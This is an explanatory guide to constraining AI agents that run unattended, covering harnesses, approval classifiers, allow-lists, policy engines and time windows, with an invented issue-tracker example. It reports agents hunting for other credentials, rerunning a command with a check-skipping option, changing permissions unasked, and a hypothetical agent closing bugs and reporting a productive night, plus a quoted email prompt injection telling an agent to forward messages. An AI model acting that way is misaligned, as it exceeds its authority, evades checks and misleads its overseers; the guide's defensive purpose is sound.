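# Setting limits for AI agents that run unattended: hours, channels, log review and staged release

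## What changes when an agent runs with nobody watching

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through other software. For example, an agent can read the receipts for a travel claim and file it, whereas a chatbot explains how to file one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, then repeats these steps until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

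Some AI agents now work at night or on a timer, when nobody is watching. An *unattended run* is a period in which the agent acts with nobody available to approve or stop each step. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets an agent up, gives it access and answers for what it does. Before an unattended run, the operator has to decide much that someone at the screen would otherwise decide as it came up: when the agent may act, where it may write, and what someone must check before leaving it alone.

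### How an agent acts

A language model produces text and nothing else. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the *harness*, does the rest. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. (Anthropic sometimes uses the word more loosely and counts the model's instructions as part of the harness. For placing limits it helps to keep the two apart, since software can refuse a request and an instruction can't.)

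*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a *tool call*, a request for an action outside the model, such as running a command or sending a message. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

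A tool call is text in which a model requests an action. In an example on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the instructions tell the model that if it needs the weather, it should end its reply with the name of a weather function and a city in brackets. When someone asks about San Francisco, the model writes that line. The harness, which is the software around the model, then extracts the line, runs the function and returns the result. Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states that the model never runs anything itself. There is always ordinary software between the request and the action, and that software can block the request.

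Bolin also points out that an agent's main output is often the changes it makes, such as edited files, rather than its closing message. That message returns control to the user, but in an unattended run no user is there to take it, and the agent has already made its changes.

A *scheduler* can start the loop instead of a person. It is a program that starts other programs when some condition is met, usually at a set time. Anthropic offers one for Claude Code, its coding agent. The user saves a prompt and chooses which code repositories and outside services the agent may use. The agent then runs on Anthropic's machines at a set time, when another program calls it, or when an event occurs in a repository, even if the user's laptop is closed. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) describes a similar feature for Codex, which runs at the scheduled time and leaves the result for review.

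Unattended runs can last for hours. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m.; it worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. This is a vendor's customer story, and presumably one of the better nights, but it shows that people do leave agents unattended for seven hours at work.

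### Three ways of limiting an agent

The easiest limit to set is a sentence in the prompt, such as "do not close any issue" or "do not write to customers." According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't affect what the harness allows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that models are probabilistic, so anything applied at the level of the model, including training, changes only what the agent tends to do. A written instruction is worth having because it makes the unwanted action rarer, but an operator who relies on it to block the action completely will eventually see it fail.

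Approval works differently. The harness pauses before a tool call, shows it to a person and waits. In Claude Code the person sees the command itself, say the one that runs a project's tests, and can allow it once, allow all commands of that form from then on, or refuse. What makes this valuable is that the person knows things nobody wrote down, such as that the folder called "old" is the one a colleague is using this week. (How closely people look is another matter: according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts they see.)

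A second model can approve an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks calls it judges dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to persuade it. The classifier can work at any hour, but it judges each call afresh and can be wrong. In Anthropic's test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it let 17% through. Anthropic recommends it over having no checks, but advises against using it to replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

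The remaining way is to set the limit before the run and have something outside the model enforce it. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete, a delete request fails whatever the model's reasons. A harness rule that blocks a particular tool works the same way, as does a network that allows traffic only to named addresses. Such an *enforced limit* does not depend on the model's cooperation or on anyone watching. Anthropic calls this approach containment and describes it as a shift from supervising what the agent does to supervising what it is able to do.

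A lecture at UT Austin reduces the design of a permission system to deciding what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The limits on what it can touch should hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same division in Codex. A sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, limits what the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy sets when it must stop and ask.

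Enforced limits are crude, so a rule against deletion blocks useful deletions as well as disastrous ones. They also apply only where someone has set them up. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, while tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

### What the absent person was doing

When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to approve or refuse its actions, and products differ in what happens when it needs approval. In Anthropic's cloud scheduler, a run stops and waits for an answer if it reaches an action that needs approval or if the classifier keeps blocking it. When Claude Code runs as a command with no way to ask the user, the harness ends the process after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Both outcomes are safe enough, but an agent that needs approval fifteen minutes after everyone has gone home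 does no more work that night.

Anthropic's scheduler does not let users approve an unattended agent's actions in advance by writing "you have my permission to do whatever is needed" or similar into the saved prompt. Because the prompt was stored ahead of time, it counts as an assignment and cannot serve as approval for particular actions during the run. Users could instead switch off the agent's requests for approval and leave its access unrestricted, but OpenAI's *Automations* documentation warns about this combination, because a background run with full access may change files, run commands and use the network without asking anyone.

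Besides approving actions, the person answered the agent's questions, which are more common in harder work. Anthropic reports that Claude stops to check in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. With nobody there to answer, the agent guesses, skips the item or halts, and unless the operator has chosen among these, the model or a product default determines which happens. The person also watched the run as a whole and could interrupt when a series of individually reasonable steps was heading toward a bad result.

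When an agent runs unattended, the operator has to decide beforehand which hours it may work, where it may write and under whose name, which actions it may never take, and what it should do when it meets a refusal or a question. Somebody also has to arrange for a record of the run and for someone to read it. These decisions are hard because the operator has to judge whole classes of commands in advance, including some that nobody has thought of, whereas a person at a prompt judges one command with its context in front of them.

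### Four causes of harmful actions

Knowing why an agent might take a dangerous action helps in choosing sensible limits. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives four reasons.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent works on what the user asked for but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for access, it began searching configuration files for other access keys it might use. This behavior is hard to catch because it isn't hostile and, up to a point, good problem-solvers also look for another way in.

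An honest mistake happens when the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. In one case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared group of machines. The agent looked through the list, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been somebody else's. The line between honest mistakes and overeagerness is blurry. Anthropic, for example, classifies the deletion of some shared code branches after a misread instruction as overeagerness. An operator probably doesn't need to care much which category a case falls into.

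An outsider can try to control an agent without a password by planting instructions in text the agent will read, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching its user's inbox finds an email containing an instruction to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. A vulnerable model might comply.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. Anthropic was describing only its own models at that time, and its statement includes no incident to use as an example, so the following one is hypothetical. Suppose a team judges its agent by how few issues stay open, and the model has come to pursue a low number for its own sake. It marks difficult bug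 reports as duplicates of one another, closes them, and reports a productive night.

Anthropic's answer to all four is to block the action. An agent whose account lacks the right to delete jobs can't delete a colleague's, whether it is confused or hijacked. Written instructions seem to protect less consistently. A clear statement of who owns which jobs may well prevent an honest mistake, but it helps much less against planted text or a model with its own aims, because the part of the system meant to follow the instruction has itself gone wrong.

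### An agent that looks after an issue tracker

The following example and its figures are invented. A software project keeps a public issue tracker, where anyone can report a fault or ask for a feature. New issues arrive around the clock, and many are duplicates or lack the details a programmer would need. The project's maintainers set up an agent that runs from 22:00 to 06:00. It reads the new issues, labels them, assigns them to people, drafts replies to those who posted them, and reports to the team. It makes about 40 changes or messages a night, but many more tool calls, since reading an issue also takes a call. The job is ordinary, and Anthropic's documentation for its scheduler gives nearly the same sample use, a weeknight run that labels new issues, assigns owners and posts a summary to the team's chat.

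The operator wants the team to start the day with a sorted list and a short summary of what came in. They also want people who report faults to hear back sooner than they do now, without staff having to get up at night to approve labels.

An unattended agent may close a serious bug report because it resembles an old one. It may promise a user a fix by Friday, apparently trying to be helpful. It may post a public reply with details of a security hole that someone reported in confidence. And since anyone can open an issue, anyone can show the agent text written solely to redirect it.

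When an agent runs under Anthropic's scheduler, anything it does through the user's linked accounts appears under the user's name. Unless the maintainers arrange otherwise, a stranger who gets a wrong or rude reply at 3 a.m. will see it as coming from one of them. Some of the people Vorwerck interviewed had already set limits on this. An engineering manager at the health company Garner Health uses auto mode in every session, but has configured it not to approve chat messages or emails to other people.

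Forty actions in eight hours is one every twelve minutes, a pace a person could easily follow if someone were watching. If one in a hundred went wrong, the project would have a bad one every two or three nights, or about a dozen a month. Most would be wrong labels, which a maintainer can easily correct. But if the agent pasted a confidential report into a public thread, by 06:00 other people might have read it and the tracker might have emailed it to everyone following the issue.

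## Writing the list of limits and choosing where each is enforced

An operator can't limit an action nobody has thought of, so the work starts with a list of everything the agent can do. A list of tools is too coarse, because one tool can cover many actions. A single issue-tracker tool may let the agent label, assign, comment on, close, merge and delete issues. A shell, the program that takes typed commands, covers nearly everything the computer can do.

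Many users of Claude Code had given standing permission for any shell command or any Python script to save clicks. Anthropic explains that auto mode drops those permissions when it starts because the most damaging commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. Narrow permissions, such as one for running a code formatter, stay. Anthropic admits that its list of over-broad permissions is incomplete. An operator's list of actions will be incomplete too, so it matters what the software does with an action the list leaves out.

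The *constraint set* is the full list of limits, with their values, that the operator fixes before a run. Each limited action needs a value (how many, how large, which targets) and a response for when the agent reaches the limit.

### Sorting the actions

Most of what agents do falls under reading, writing, sending, spending or deleting. Reading changes nothing, but it is how planted instructions and confidential text get into the model's prompt. Writing alters a record, such as the label on an issue. Sending delivers messages to people. Spending uses up money or a paid quota, and it happens every time the harness calls the model. Deleting destroys information.

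The operator then asks who feels the effect of each action and whether anyone can reverse it. An action's name often suggests the wrong answers, so it is safer to sort actions by everything that happens after the call. Assigning an issue to a maintainer is a write that one click can reverse, but most trackers also email the maintainer, and nobody can recall the email. Similarly, deleting a public comment doesn't remove the copies in followers' inboxes.

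Sometimes the answers are a reason to replace the action with a different one. An agent that closes duplicate bug reports will occasionally close a report of a new bug by mistake. If it adds a "possible duplicate" label instead, the maintainers get the same information and the person who reported the bug isn't alarmed to find the report closed.

Some actions are tolerable separately but dangerous together. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse, a vice-president at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Eric Johnson, a fellow of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They advise operators never to give one component all three of these abilities: reading sensitive data, reading untrusted content and communicating with outsiders. The issue-tracker agent could easily end up with all three. It has to read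 text from strangers to do its job, and being able to answer them is useful. It doesn't need the confidential security reports, so the operator should remove its access to them.

### Refusing whatever is not on the list

An *allow-list* names what the agent may do, and the software refuses every other request. A list of prohibitions lets through anything the operator forgot, and the operator may learn of the omission from the damage it causes. An allow-list will have gaps too, but when it leaves out something useful, the refusal appears in the log and the operator can correct the list the next day.

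Agents find such gaps without malice. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update), product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permission itself, which nobody had told it to do. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed its preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. An operator who had forbidden the obvious wrong actions would probably have missed that option.

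Rittenhouse and Johnson, who wrote their guidance with three AWS security specialists, call refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They argue that "the model is never the control", because people can talk it out of its instructions. Monitoring systems trained on human activity misjudge agents, so Help Net Security reports that they advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's behaviour before tuning the alarms. The agent is already at work during those 30 days, whereas a rule at the tool call works from the first night, even when the prompt contains planted instructions. Rittenhouse and Johnson would let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, and send high-impact ones to a person whatever the confidence score.

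Help Net Security cites no experiment in support of this, and AWS has a commercial interest because its own product for controlling agents refuses by default. The SANS Institute also marks AWS's session at the accompanying event as sponsored by AWS. The reasoning still seems sound, but refusal by default controls only whether the agent may post a reply, so an agent with permission to post can still post something false.

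Few organisations seem to work this way. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. When they named their two main controls, an explicit definition of what the agent may do came last, with a quarter of the votes, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. The sponsor appears to be Illumio, which sells software for containing intruders inside a network. Raghu Nandakumara, one of its vice-presidents, attributes the low ranking to the difficulty of saying what a new agent should be allowed to do and the fear of breaking the workflow that made it useful. He says organisations postpone the list until they understand the agent better, which rarely happens.

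Cequence Security, which also sells security software, found a similar gap. In its *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% of the IT and security leaders surveyed were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% actually gave agents only that much. Both companies profit from alarm, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Whatever the true figures, it takes little effort to follow Nandakumara's advice to write down the three or four things the agent needs to do and limit it to those.

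### Four places where a limit can sit

A limit can be enforced in the prompt, the harness, the agent's credentials and the operating system, or the service that receives the request. These options differ in what they can stop and how much work they create.

A sentence in the prompt takes a minute to write and needs almost no upkeep. It is also the only place for limits that software can't test, such as "don't promise a date for a fix". But it can fail badly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a shop's customer-service agent, with a written policy that refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card. A simulated customer, instructed to complain if the agent refused, had paid by credit card but asked for the refund on PayPal, and the model tried to send it there.

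The harness can do better because every tool call passes through it with its details. It can refuse a call because of its target, its size, or the number of similar calls the agent has already made. Some operators use a *policy engine*, a separate program that checks each proposed action against written rules and allows or refuses it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for keeping the rules outside both the agent and its tools, since checks scattered across many tools' code become hard to audit. If the rules would always refuse an action, AWS's engine also removes it from the model's list of tools so the model doesn't try to use it.

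A policy engine governs only the calls that go through it. If the agent has a shell and can find a saved password, it can reach the tracker by another route. Someone also has to review the rules whenever a tool changes or the agent gets a new task, and this often doesn't happen. In the Cequence Security survey, 49% of the organisations that limited agents' outside connections to an approved list had a team that regularly maintained and audited the list.

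Credentials and the operating system block actions that the harness misses. AWS tells operators to assume that an agent can do anything its keys and permissions allow, and to design accordingly. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends giving every agent its own identity, with temporary credentials limited to a narrow purpose. These credentials restrict the agent even if the harness is misconfigured.

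Permissions are coarse. On many trackers, a single permission covers both labelling an issue and closing it, and ordinary permissions can't limit an agent to forty actions a night. Access controls can also need a lot of upkeep. Anthropic describes a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Many teams avoid this work by letting the agent use a person's account. In a Palo Alto Networks survey covered by Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. An agent that uses a maintainer's token has all the maintainer's rights, including the right to delete, and the tracker no longer shows which of them acted.

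The receiving service can make that distinction if the agent has its own account. In the design Vuppala made after his test, the assistant's connection can check who has access to a dashboard but can't change that access. A separate service holds the credential for changing access, which the assistant never sees. If the assistant tries to grant access directly, the application refuses, whether the attempt was prompted by a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning. The person's consent covers one request for one dashboard and expires if the assistant doesn't use it. If the connection drops after the request goes in, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same method would keep an agent from posting a reply twice.

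A limit is strongest here because the request has no other route. But someone has to build it, and an operator who rents a tracker gets only the controls the supplier offers.

What a limit covers usually determines where to enforce it. A block on actions the agent should never take belongs in the credentials or the receiving service. Limits on quantities and targets belong in the harness, which can count and compare. Limits on wording have to go in the prompt, with a person reading the result. For the worst outcomes, it makes sense to enforce the limit in two places, since each will sometimes be misconfigured.

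### The form of a rule

A rule that software can check needs a trigger, a condition and a response. AgentSpec, a rule system for agents, uses these parts under the names trigger, predicate and enforcement. For the issue-tracker agent, a rule on labels might look like this in plain pseudocode (the numbers are invented):

```
WHEN  the agent calls add_label(issue, label)

IF    the tracker lists the issue as public
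AND   the label is on the project's list
AND   the agent has added fewer than 3 labels to this issue tonight
AND   the agent has added fewer than 48 labels in total tonight
THEN  carry out the call and add 1 to both counts

ELSE  refuse the call, give the agent the reason,
      log the refusal, and let the run continue
```

For the first condition, the harness has to get the issue's public status from the tracker, because the model could wrongly report that the issue is public. AWS makes the same distinction between trusted data and data supplied by the model in an example about discounts. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order size, so the rule has to check that size against a fixed bound.

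Operators with a handful of rules can write them in ordinary code. For larger sets, Rittenhouse and Johnson name Open Policy Agent and Cedar. Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine with its own rule language, Rego. Cedar, from AWS, is an open-source language whose rules begin with "permit" or "forbid". Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a "forbid" overrides any "permit", so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

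Cedar leaves out loops and anything that needs memory, which keeps decisions fast and lets a program analyse the rules mathematically. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule blocks every refund the first was meant to permit, although each looks reasonable alone, and the analysis reports the conflict. The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule set. Suppose a rule gives a discount on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused, even though the extra condition looks like a tightening.

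Cedar has no memory, so it can't keep the pseudocode's two label counts. The harness would have to keep them and pass the current numbers to Cedar with each request.

### What a strict checker achieves

Some rules concern the order of actions, for example that an agent must verify a customer's identity before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built Agent-C for such rules. Its rule language has terms for "before", "after", "in sequence", "always" and "at least once". A rule can also refer to facts held by the tools, such as who owns an order.

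Agent-C keeps a *trace*, a record of every call so far with its inputs, its result and the relevant facts at that moment. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The call passes if τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, where τ is the trace and Ψ is the rules. This means that at least one way of finishing the run would obey every rule. For example, a rule that an agent must close every file it opens doesn't block it from opening a file, because it can still close the file later. If no way of finishing would obey every rule, Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another. After a set number of failures, it records an error and sends nothing to the tool.

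"Temporal" in the paper's title refers to this ordering of steps. Events in the trace have sequence numbers but no time of day, so Agent-C's "before" is unrelated to clock-time rules such as "not before 22:00".

Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. They compared it with no guardrail, with AgentSpec, and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each action against a policy written in plain English. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility, the share in which it also completed the job.

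| Guardrail | Conformance, average of three open models | Utility, shop tasks (Qwen3-32B) | Utility, airline tasks (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard let an agent disclose order details to a customer whose identity it hadn't checked, and AgentSpec failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. Stronger commercial models broke fewer rules without a guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of tasks and GPT-5 in 83.7%, and Agent-C raised both to 100%. But on the 17 shop tasks with a scheming customer, Sonnet 4.5 without a guard followed the rules in only 23.5%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on their own.

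Strict rules mostly didn't make the agent less useful, probably because it gets a chance to try something better when a call is refused. The exception was the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec completed slightly more. With checking, an ordinary task took about 480 seconds, compared with 333 with no guardrail. That delay would matter if a customer were waiting, but hardly at all if the agent were working through the night.

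The 100% figure applies only to the rules as written. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeys the rules and Agent-C allows a call, the trace still obeys them. They don't prove that the rules cover everything the operator cares about. For example, an agent can satisfy a rule that it must read an issue before replying to it, then copy a password from the issue into the reply. The solver can't detect that leak unless another rule covers passwords.

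The proof has two further conditions that matter for an unattended run. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while Agent-C is checking. A public tracker can break that assumption, since a maintainer could mark an issue confidential between the check and the reply. The guarantee for a whole run also covers only runs that end properly, so if an operator's software kills the agent halfway, a duty such as closing a file may remain undone.

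Writing rules in a formal language takes skill, but a model can help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy from English, and in a test with the smallest Qwen3 model, its rules gave the same conformance and utility on the ordinary shop tasks as the hand-written ones. Somebody still has to decide what the English policy should say.

### What happens when the agent reaches a limit

The harness can refuse the call and let the run continue, hold the action for a person to review, or end the run. Refusal suits minor actions with an easy alternative, such as applying a label that doesn't exist, since the agent can pick another. Holding suits useful actions that a person should see first, such as closing an issue. At night, nobody will look at a held action until morning, so it should go into a queue while the agent continues with other work. Ending the run is appropriate when there are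 signs that something is wrong with the agent itself, or when a budget has run out.

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the harness returns the reason to the model, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

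Three refusals in a row suggest that an agent keeps retrying a blocked action. The total of twenty catches an agent that mixes refused calls with permitted ones and so never reaches three in a row. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before collecting twenty false refusals, and three in a row would almost never occur if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because an agent that retries a wrongly blocked action in slightly different words is likely to be blocked again. But a person ought to look at that case too, whether the agent or the classifier is mistaken.

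If an operator applies this rule to hand-set limits, an agent that has used up its 48 labels will be refused each time it tries to use another, and three attempts would end a run that was merely busy. The refusal message should therefore state that no labels remain for the night, so that the model turns to other work.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checker that does the opposite. It sends a doubtful change back to the agent for revision at most twice, and then the harness carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. This is reasonable for a system meant to help agents finish more tasks, since the checker is partly a model and may be wrong. On simulated telephone-support tasks, the checker raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by an average of 16.9 percentage points. It would be useless as a safety limit, because an agent could get a forbidden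 change through by proposing it three times.

Rittenhouse and Johnson instead recommend *circuit breakers*, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. They argue that an agent that gets a warning won't stop and reconsider as a person might. The harm from a sudden stop depends on the work. If the issue-tracker agent stops at 2 a.m., some issues stay unsorted until morning. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave it incomplete, so its operator would need a way to finish or reverse the job before relying on a circuit breaker.

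### A constraint set for the issue-tracker agent

The following list and its figures are invented. On a usual night the agent's 40 changes and messages are 24 labels, 8 assignments, 7 draft replies and 1 report to the team. Labels, assignments and draft replies each have a cap of twice their usual number, and the total has a cap of 60, one and a half times the usual. The agent can then apply more labels than normal on a night with many duplicates, but it can't do twice as much of everything.

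| Action | Kind, people affected, way back | Value | Where the limit sits | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues | Read; nobody; nothing to reverse | Public issues only; no confidential reports | Credentials | Refuse and continue |
| Add a label | Write; maintainers; one click | Labels on the project's list; 3 per issue; 48 a night | Harness | Refuse and continue |
| Assign an issue | Write, and an email; maintainers; the email stays sent | Five named maintainers; 1 per issue; 16 a night | Harness | Refuse and continue |
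| Draft a reply | Write; nobody until a person posts it; discard the draft | 1 per issue; 14 a night | Harness | Refuse and continue |
| Wording of drafts | No promised dates, no security details | Every draft | Prompt, then a person's reading | The person rewrites it |
| Post a public reply | Send; the public; none | 0 | Credentials and harness | Hold as a draft |
| Close an issue | Write, and an email; the person who reported it; reopen | 0 | Harness | Hold as a suggestion in the report |
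| Report to the team | Send; maintainers; none | 1 a night | Harness | Refuse and continue |
| Use the model | Spend; the operator; none | $20 a night | Harness and the model supplier's account | End the run |
| Delete anything, change permissions, or take any action not on this list | Any | 0 | Credentials where possible, otherwise the harness | Refuse and continue |
| All changes and messages together | | 60 a night | Harness | End the run |
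| Refusals | | 3 in a row or 20 a night | Harness | End the run |
| Hours | | *Open* | *Open* | *Open* |
| Channels | | *Open* | *Open* | *Open* |

The harness enforces the ban on closing issues because the tracker's permission for labelling also covers closing. That makes the ban weaker than the one on deletion, and the operator should move it to the tracker if the tracker ever offers a permission to label without closing. The agent has no shell, so it has no obvious way around the harness. If the run ends early, the harness sends the team a short notice with the reason, since the agent can no longer write its report.

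## Setting the hours in which the agent may act

The constraint set for the issue-tracker agent still has no entry for hours. The maintainers want the agent to work from 22:00 to 06:00. The scheduler can start it at 22:00, but that doesn't determine when it stops or when the replies it has drafted reach the public.

### Four limits on time

A *timing window* is the span of hours in which an agent may start, act or publish. Starting, acting and publishing each need a separate setting, and so does the length of a run.

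A start window controls only when the scheduler may start a run. Suppose the window is open from 22:00 to 06:00, and a run begins at 05:50 with more than an hour of work waiting. At 07:00 the agent is still relabelling issues while the first maintainer reads them, which the window allows because the run started before 06:00.

A limit on run length only partly helps keep an agent within its permitted hours, because a run can start shortly before they end. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its *How automations work* gives a default limit of 60 minutes for agent jobs that run in a separate session, so a run that starts at 05:50 would end by 06:50. An agent that works all night needs a limit of eight hours, and with that setting the same run could continue until 13:50.

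An *action window* sets the hours in which the agent may make changes. The harness checks the clock every time the model requests a change. If the window closes at 06:00, the harness allows a label at 05:59 but refuses one at 06:01, whenever the run began. The harness has to use its own clock, because the model has only the times in its prompt. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, which documents the open-source agent Hermes, a scheduled job's prompt includes the time of the run. In a run that began at 22:00, that time is five hours out of date by 03:00.

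OpenClaw's activeHours setting restricts a job to a window in a chosen time zone. Active hours used to belong to the "heartbeat", a recurring check that users configured for their agents. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that these checks are now ordinary jobs, each with its own hours. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* adds that if a task carried over from the heartbeat is due outside its active hours, the scheduler skips that run and tries again at the job's next scheduled time. This check applies when a run is due to start, so an operator shouldn't assume that it also stops a run already under way.

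A publishing window controls when text reaches other people. A reply drafted at 03:00 can wait until someone is at work to handle the response. The window has to cover every way the agent can send text. In OpenClaw, a user can turn off the scheduler's delivery of results, but OpenClaw's *Automation delivery* notes that the agent can still send messages with its own messaging tool if a chat route is available. A window set only on the scheduler's delivery would miss those messages.

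### Putting the clock into the access rules

Access policies can also limit the hours in which an agent's credentials work. AWS compares the details of each request with a policy, and its *IAM JSON policy elements* lists the current time among the things a policy can test. The test uses the time of the request, regardless of when the run started. Google Cloud's *Configuring time and day access conditions* includes a rule for requests between 09:30 and 17:30 in Los Angeles, and Google Cloud's *Configure temporary access* describes access that starts and stops on a recurring schedule.

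A rented issue tracker may have no such conditions. If it lets the operator choose when an access token expires, a token issued at 22:00 that expires at 06:00 has much the same effect.

SecurityBrief reports that Google's advice on access rules for AI services and agents' tools highlighted a condition that allows access only during weekday business hours. The issue-tracker agent works outside those hours, which needs justifying because nobody is there to stop it. The maintainers get a sorted list in the morning, and they and the agent rarely edit the same issue at once. These benefits justify letting the agent label issues while nobody is there, but a public reply is harder to take back. The agent may therefore publish replies only between 09:00 and 16:00, which gives the maintainers time to notice a bad one before they go home.

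### Time zones, midnight and clock changes

The operator and the recipient may be in different time zones, and the law sometimes specifies whose local time applies. Under the US Federal Communications Commission's rules on telephone sales, as they stood in 2024, nobody may start a sales call to a home before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the recipient's local time. An agent in New York that starts dialling at 9 a.m. would call Los Angeles at 6 a.m. To call both cities within a single window, it would have to wait until 11 a.m. New York time and stop at 9 p.m.

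In February 2024 the Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that generally requires the recipient's prior consent for calls using them. An agent that makes sales calls in a synthetic voice must meet both this consent requirement and the separate rule on calling hours. The hours rule limits only when a call may start, so a call that begins at 20:55 can run past 21:00.

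The issue tracker's publishing window should follow the maintainers' clock, because the window exists so that one of them is present. The operator still has to make sure the software uses that clock. According to OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting*, a repeating schedule with no stated time zone follows the clock of the machine that runs the scheduler, while a one-off time with no stated zone is in UTC, the world reference time. If a maintainer in New York enters 22:00 for a one-off job without stating a zone, the job will therefore start at 17:00 or 18:00 local time, depending on the season.

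A window set in UTC shifts in local time when the clocks change. The time-of-day condition in Oracle's cloud uses UTC, and Oracle's *Restricting Access to Resources Based on Time Frame* tells users to update the policy whenever their clocks change. In New York, 09:00 to 16:00 in winter is 14:00 to 21:00 UTC. If nobody edits the rule in spring, the window moves to 10:00 to 17:00 local time, and the agent's last replies go out as the maintainers are leaving.

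Naming a place avoids most of this, because the software then looks up the local time for each date. In Hermes, a job set for 09:00 in New York runs at 09:00 there all year. A recipient in London normally gets its output at 14:00, but gets it at 13:00 during the autumn week when Britain has changed its clocks and the United States hasn't.

Even when the time zone is set by a named place, a window of 22:00 to 06:00 usually contains the clock change. On one night in spring the clocks skip an hour, so the window lasts seven hours. In New York, 02:30 does not occur that night, so a job cannot run at that time. On one night in autumn an hour repeats, so the window lasts nine hours and a poorly written scheduler may run a 01:30 job twice. The harness should measure the length of a run in elapsed time, because subtracting the clock times would give eight hours on both nights.

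Windows that cross midnight cause simpler mistakes. A rule that requires the time to be after 22:00 *and* before 06:00 is never true, so the agent never works; the rule needs "or". A rule that allows only weekdays would stop Friday night's run at midnight and let Sunday night's begin at midnight, which probably nobody intended, because 01:00 on Saturday belongs to Friday's shift. If the nightly cap of 60 changes resets with the calendar date, the agent can make 60 changes before midnight and 60 after it.

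One solution is to label each moment with the date on which its night began. The following check is invented:

```
BEFORE each change or message from the agent:

now   = the harness's clock, in the maintainers' time zone
night = the calendar date 6 hours before now

IF    now is 22:00 or later, OR now is before 06:00
AND   no freeze applies
AND   the run has lasted less than 8 hours
AND   the count for this night is below 60
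THEN  go on to the other rules

ELSE  refuse the call and give the agent the reason
```

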